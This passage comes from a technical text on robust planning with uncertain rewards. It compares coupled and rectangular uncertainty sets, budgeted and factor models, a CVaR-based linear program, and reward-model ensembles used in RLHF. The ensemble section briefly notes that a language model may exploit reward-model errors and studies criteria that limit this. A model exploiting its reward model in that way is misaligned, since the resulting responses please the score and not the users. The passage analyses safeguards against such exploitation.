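Gadot and colleagues use the formula to train an agent without the rectangular hull. For a given policy, the worst reward function in the ball is

$$r(s,a) = r_0(s,a) - \alpha\,\frac{d(s,a)}{\lVert d\rVert_2},$$

so the agent loses the most reward where it goes most often. Ordinary value iteration cannot optimise this, because changing the policy changes $d$ and with it the reward. Their algorithm instead estimates how often the policy visits each pair, calculates the worst reward function and adjusts the policy slightly to do better under it. They prove that with exact calculations the distance from the best guarantee shrinks at least in proportion to $1/k$ after $k$ steps.

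Their first experiment compares this method with an s-rectangular one in random problems with 5, 10 or 15 states and five actions. They trained both agents on the written rewards, then tested them on 1,000 reward functions drawn from a normal distribution with correlated errors. The coupled method had a higher average return over the worst 5% of these draws and was less sensitive to the choice of $\alpha$.

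Sensitivity to $\alpha$ matters here because $\alpha$ limits the error in each state for the s-rectangular agent but only the total error for the coupled agent. At equal values of $\alpha$, the s-rectangular agent therefore faces a stronger adversary, so the fair comparison is between each method at its best $\alpha$. The experiment also used problems with only 15 states, where the two penalties can differ by a factor of at most $\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.9, so it does not test the much larger gaps possible in bigger problems.

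The second experiment uses two simulated control tasks. In one, a car must build up speed to climb a hill, and in the other, a four-legged robot called Ant must run forward. Each task adds a penalty that applies within a certain range, for weak accelerations in the car's case and for staying too close to the centre line in Ant's. The range was 1 in training. In testing, it varied from 0 to 2 for the car and from 0 to 4 for Ant. Gadot and colleagues compared their agent with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and with domain randomisation, which varies the reward during training.

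Over ten runs with different random seeds, their agent did better than both the standard agent and the one trained with domain randomisation when the range was far from its training value, even though only the domain randomisation agent had trained on other ranges. Their agent also beat the standard agent on the unchanged reward, which they suggest may be a general benefit of regularisation (penalising extreme solutions). This makes it harder to attribute the gains to robustness alone. Neither comparison agent used a rectangular set, so the experiment shows that spreading out visits can help, but not how much a rectangular set would have reduced performance.

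The trained agents follow a stored policy, so they have no opportunity to abandon it. An agent that recomputed its policy midway with the same $\alpha$ would count only future visits in $d$, not past visits or those on other branches, so it could change its plan for the same reasons as the greenhouse robot.

### Limiting how much can go wrong at once

Researchers have also proposed sets that lie between full coupling and full independence, mostly for uncertain transitions. Grand-Clément describes a model, named after the saying that lightning does not strike twice, in which the adversary may depart from the expected transition probabilities at most $k$ times in a run. If the state includes the number of departures so far, the problem can be solved by working backwards, and the agent needs to remember only that one extra number. But the agent has to observe each departure, and Grand-Clément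 questions how it could if it sees only the resulting states. An agent that never sees its rewards has the same difficulty.

When applied to rewards, a budget that limits the number of bad cells can also rule out the loss it should guard against. Suppose a route crosses six lava cells, each of which might subtract 8. With $k = 1$, the planner allows for a loss of only 8. But if Alice's reward function is wrong about lava, it is wrong about all six cells, and the loss is 48, as the state-by-state minimum correctly predicts. To account for this, the designer would need to limit the number of mistaken weights instead of the number of bad cells.

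A related model, k-rectangularity, requires the adversary's choices along each run to be compatible with at least one member of the original set. The number $k$ limits how many forms the remaining uncertainty can take given the choices already made. For rewards, this requirement resembles the path-level worst case. However, the model assumes that the agent sees each of the adversary's choices after acting. An agent that saw its rewards this way could rule out hypotheses as it acted, which the greenhouse robot cannot do.

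Factor models tie the uncertainty in many states to a few underlying quantities. Grand-Clément shows that evaluating a policy is NP-hard even with a single factor when transitions are uncertain and rewards depend on the next state. For rewards, the natural factors are the weights on features. If each weight varies independently and features are never negative, as with counts of terrain cells, the state-by-state minimum is exact. It can be too low when a feature can be positive or negative. Suppose the feature is the area of herbs minus the area of flowers, and its weight lies between −1 and 1. Planting three square metres of each gives a total reward of 0 whatever the weight, but the state-by-state minimum uses a weight of −1 for the herbs and 1 for the flowers, giving −6.

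Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026), in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, use shared quantities to tighten a rectangular set. In one example, a Mars rover communicates over two unreliable channels. Its chance of success at each position is a known combination of the channels' unknown reliabilities. The usual method estimates a separate confidence interval for every transition probability. Schnitzer and colleagues combine all the intervals to narrow down the reliabilities, then use the result to shrink each interval.

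The improvement can be large. On the smallest rover problem, with 100,000 sampled runs, the separate intervals bounded the truly optimal policy's probability of meeting its goal only between 0 and 0.797. The combined intervals narrowed this to between 0.488 and 0.515 and took 115 seconds to build and solve, compared with 92 seconds for the separate intervals. The computation exceeded the two-hour limit with a tighter set, which keeps more of the links within each state-action pair.

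The sets that Schnitzer and colleagues solve are all still rectangular, so the adversary can assign a channel different reliabilities at different positions. They accept this because planning with coupled transitions is NP-hard in general. This compromise isn't necessary when the rewards are uncertain but the transitions are known.

### Planners that keep the coupling

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves point to a linear programming method for their trajectory-wide criterion. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) developed the approach further in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*. Their agent infers a distribution over reward functions from demonstrations and calculates a policy's expected return $R_k$ under each one. It then maximises a mixture of the average return and the conditional value at risk, which is the average over the worst hypotheses with a chosen total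 probability $\varepsilon$:

$$\lambda \sum_k \mu_k R_k + (1-\lambda)\,\max_{x}\Big[\,x - \frac1\varepsilon \sum_k \mu_k \max(0,\ x - R_k)\Big].$$

The returns are linear in the occupancy measure, so this is also a linear program. Each $R_k$ applies a single reward function to all states, which preserves the coupling.

In the original lava problem, the direct route averages 6. The worst half of its outcomes, by probability, is split equally between −6 and 10, so its conditional value at risk is 2 with $\varepsilon = ½$. The agent therefore values the route at $2 + 4\lambda$ and prefers it to the detour's certain 4 if $\lambda$ is above ½. The designer can adjust the agent's caution without relying on the single worst sample.

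This agent is not dynamically consistent either. In the greenhouse with equally likely hypotheses and $\varepsilon = ½$, it values the plan to gamble at ½ and the plan to decline at $\lambda/2$. In room 2, it values gambling at $-(1-\lambda)$ and declining at 0. For any $\lambda$ below 1, it therefore plans to gamble but declines when it reaches room 2. A designer who uses this planner should store its policy or give the robot the record of $p$ and $b$ described earlier.

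When the problem is too large for a linear program, a reinforcement learning agent can still keep the coupling between states. It can estimate its return under each reward hypothesis from a batch of runs, shift weight towards the hypotheses where it did worst, and train on the weighted average reward. Each training step uses a single reward function for all states.

### Ensembles of reward models

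Developers face the same choice when they train language models on human feedback. They first fit a reward model, a network that scores responses, to data on which of two responses people prefer. They then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. Because the language model may exploit the reward model's errors, some developers fit several reward models and train on the lowest score each response receives.

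If $x$ is a prompt, $y$ the response and $r_k$ the $k$-th reward model, the two ways to take the worst case are

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\min_k r_k(x,y)\Big] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_k\ \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[r_k(x,y)\big].$$

The first treats prompts as independent, since a different reward model can be the right one for each. It is both the path-level and the step-level criterion because each response receives a single score. The second is the whole-plan criterion, which uses one worst-case model for the entire policy.

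Here prompts correspond to rooms, and the numbers are the same as in the greenhouse example. Suppose half the prompts are programming questions, and the language model gives each a thorough answer that model A scores at 2 and model B at 0. The rest are casual questions, which it can answer with a standard reply, scored at 0 by both models, or a brief one, scored at −1 by A and 1 by B. The whole-policy criterion selects brief replies, which guarantee an average of ½ under either model, while the per-response criterion selects standard ones. If either A or B correctly describes what users want on all prompts, the per-response criterion gives up that guarantee.

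Reward models may instead be wrong on different prompts. Suppose there are five of them, and every prompt has a defective response that one model scores at 10 and the others at 0. Each model makes this error on a fifth of the prompts. All five score a sound response at 1.5. Always giving the defective response earns an average of 2 from every model, so the whole-policy criterion prefers it. The per-response minimum scores the defective response at 0 and therefore selects the sound one.

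The choice between the whole-policy criterion and the per-response minimum depends on what the ensemble of reward models represents. The whole-policy criterion fits if the models are rival accounts of what people want, one of which holds everywhere, while the per-response minimum is safer if they are imperfect measurements of the same thing, each with its own errors. Neither helps if all the models overrate the same bad responses.

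The zero-point problem also affects the per-response minimum. When developers fit a reward model only to comparisons between responses to the same prompt, the data determine the differences between scores but not their level. Suppose model A scores two responses at 2 and 3, and model B scores them at 12 and 11. The responses' lowest scores are 2 and 3, so the second response wins. If A's scores were 20 points higher, they would fit the comparisons equally well, but the lowest scores would be 12 and 11 and the first response would win. As before, developers can fix this by subtracting a reference value from each model's scores, in this case the model's score for a reference response to the same prompt.

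A developer who trains with the whole-policy criterion can reintroduce dynamic inconsistency when the system is in use. Developers often improve quality by generating several responses to a prompt and keeping the one with the highest score. If the system ranks the responses by their lowest score across the ensemble, it replans after seeing the prompt. On a casual question, it would discard the brief replies that training favoured, just as the robot declines the gamble in room 2. Ranking the responses by a fixed weighted average of the reward models' scores, with 0.4 on A and 0.6 on B, would keep the brief replies.
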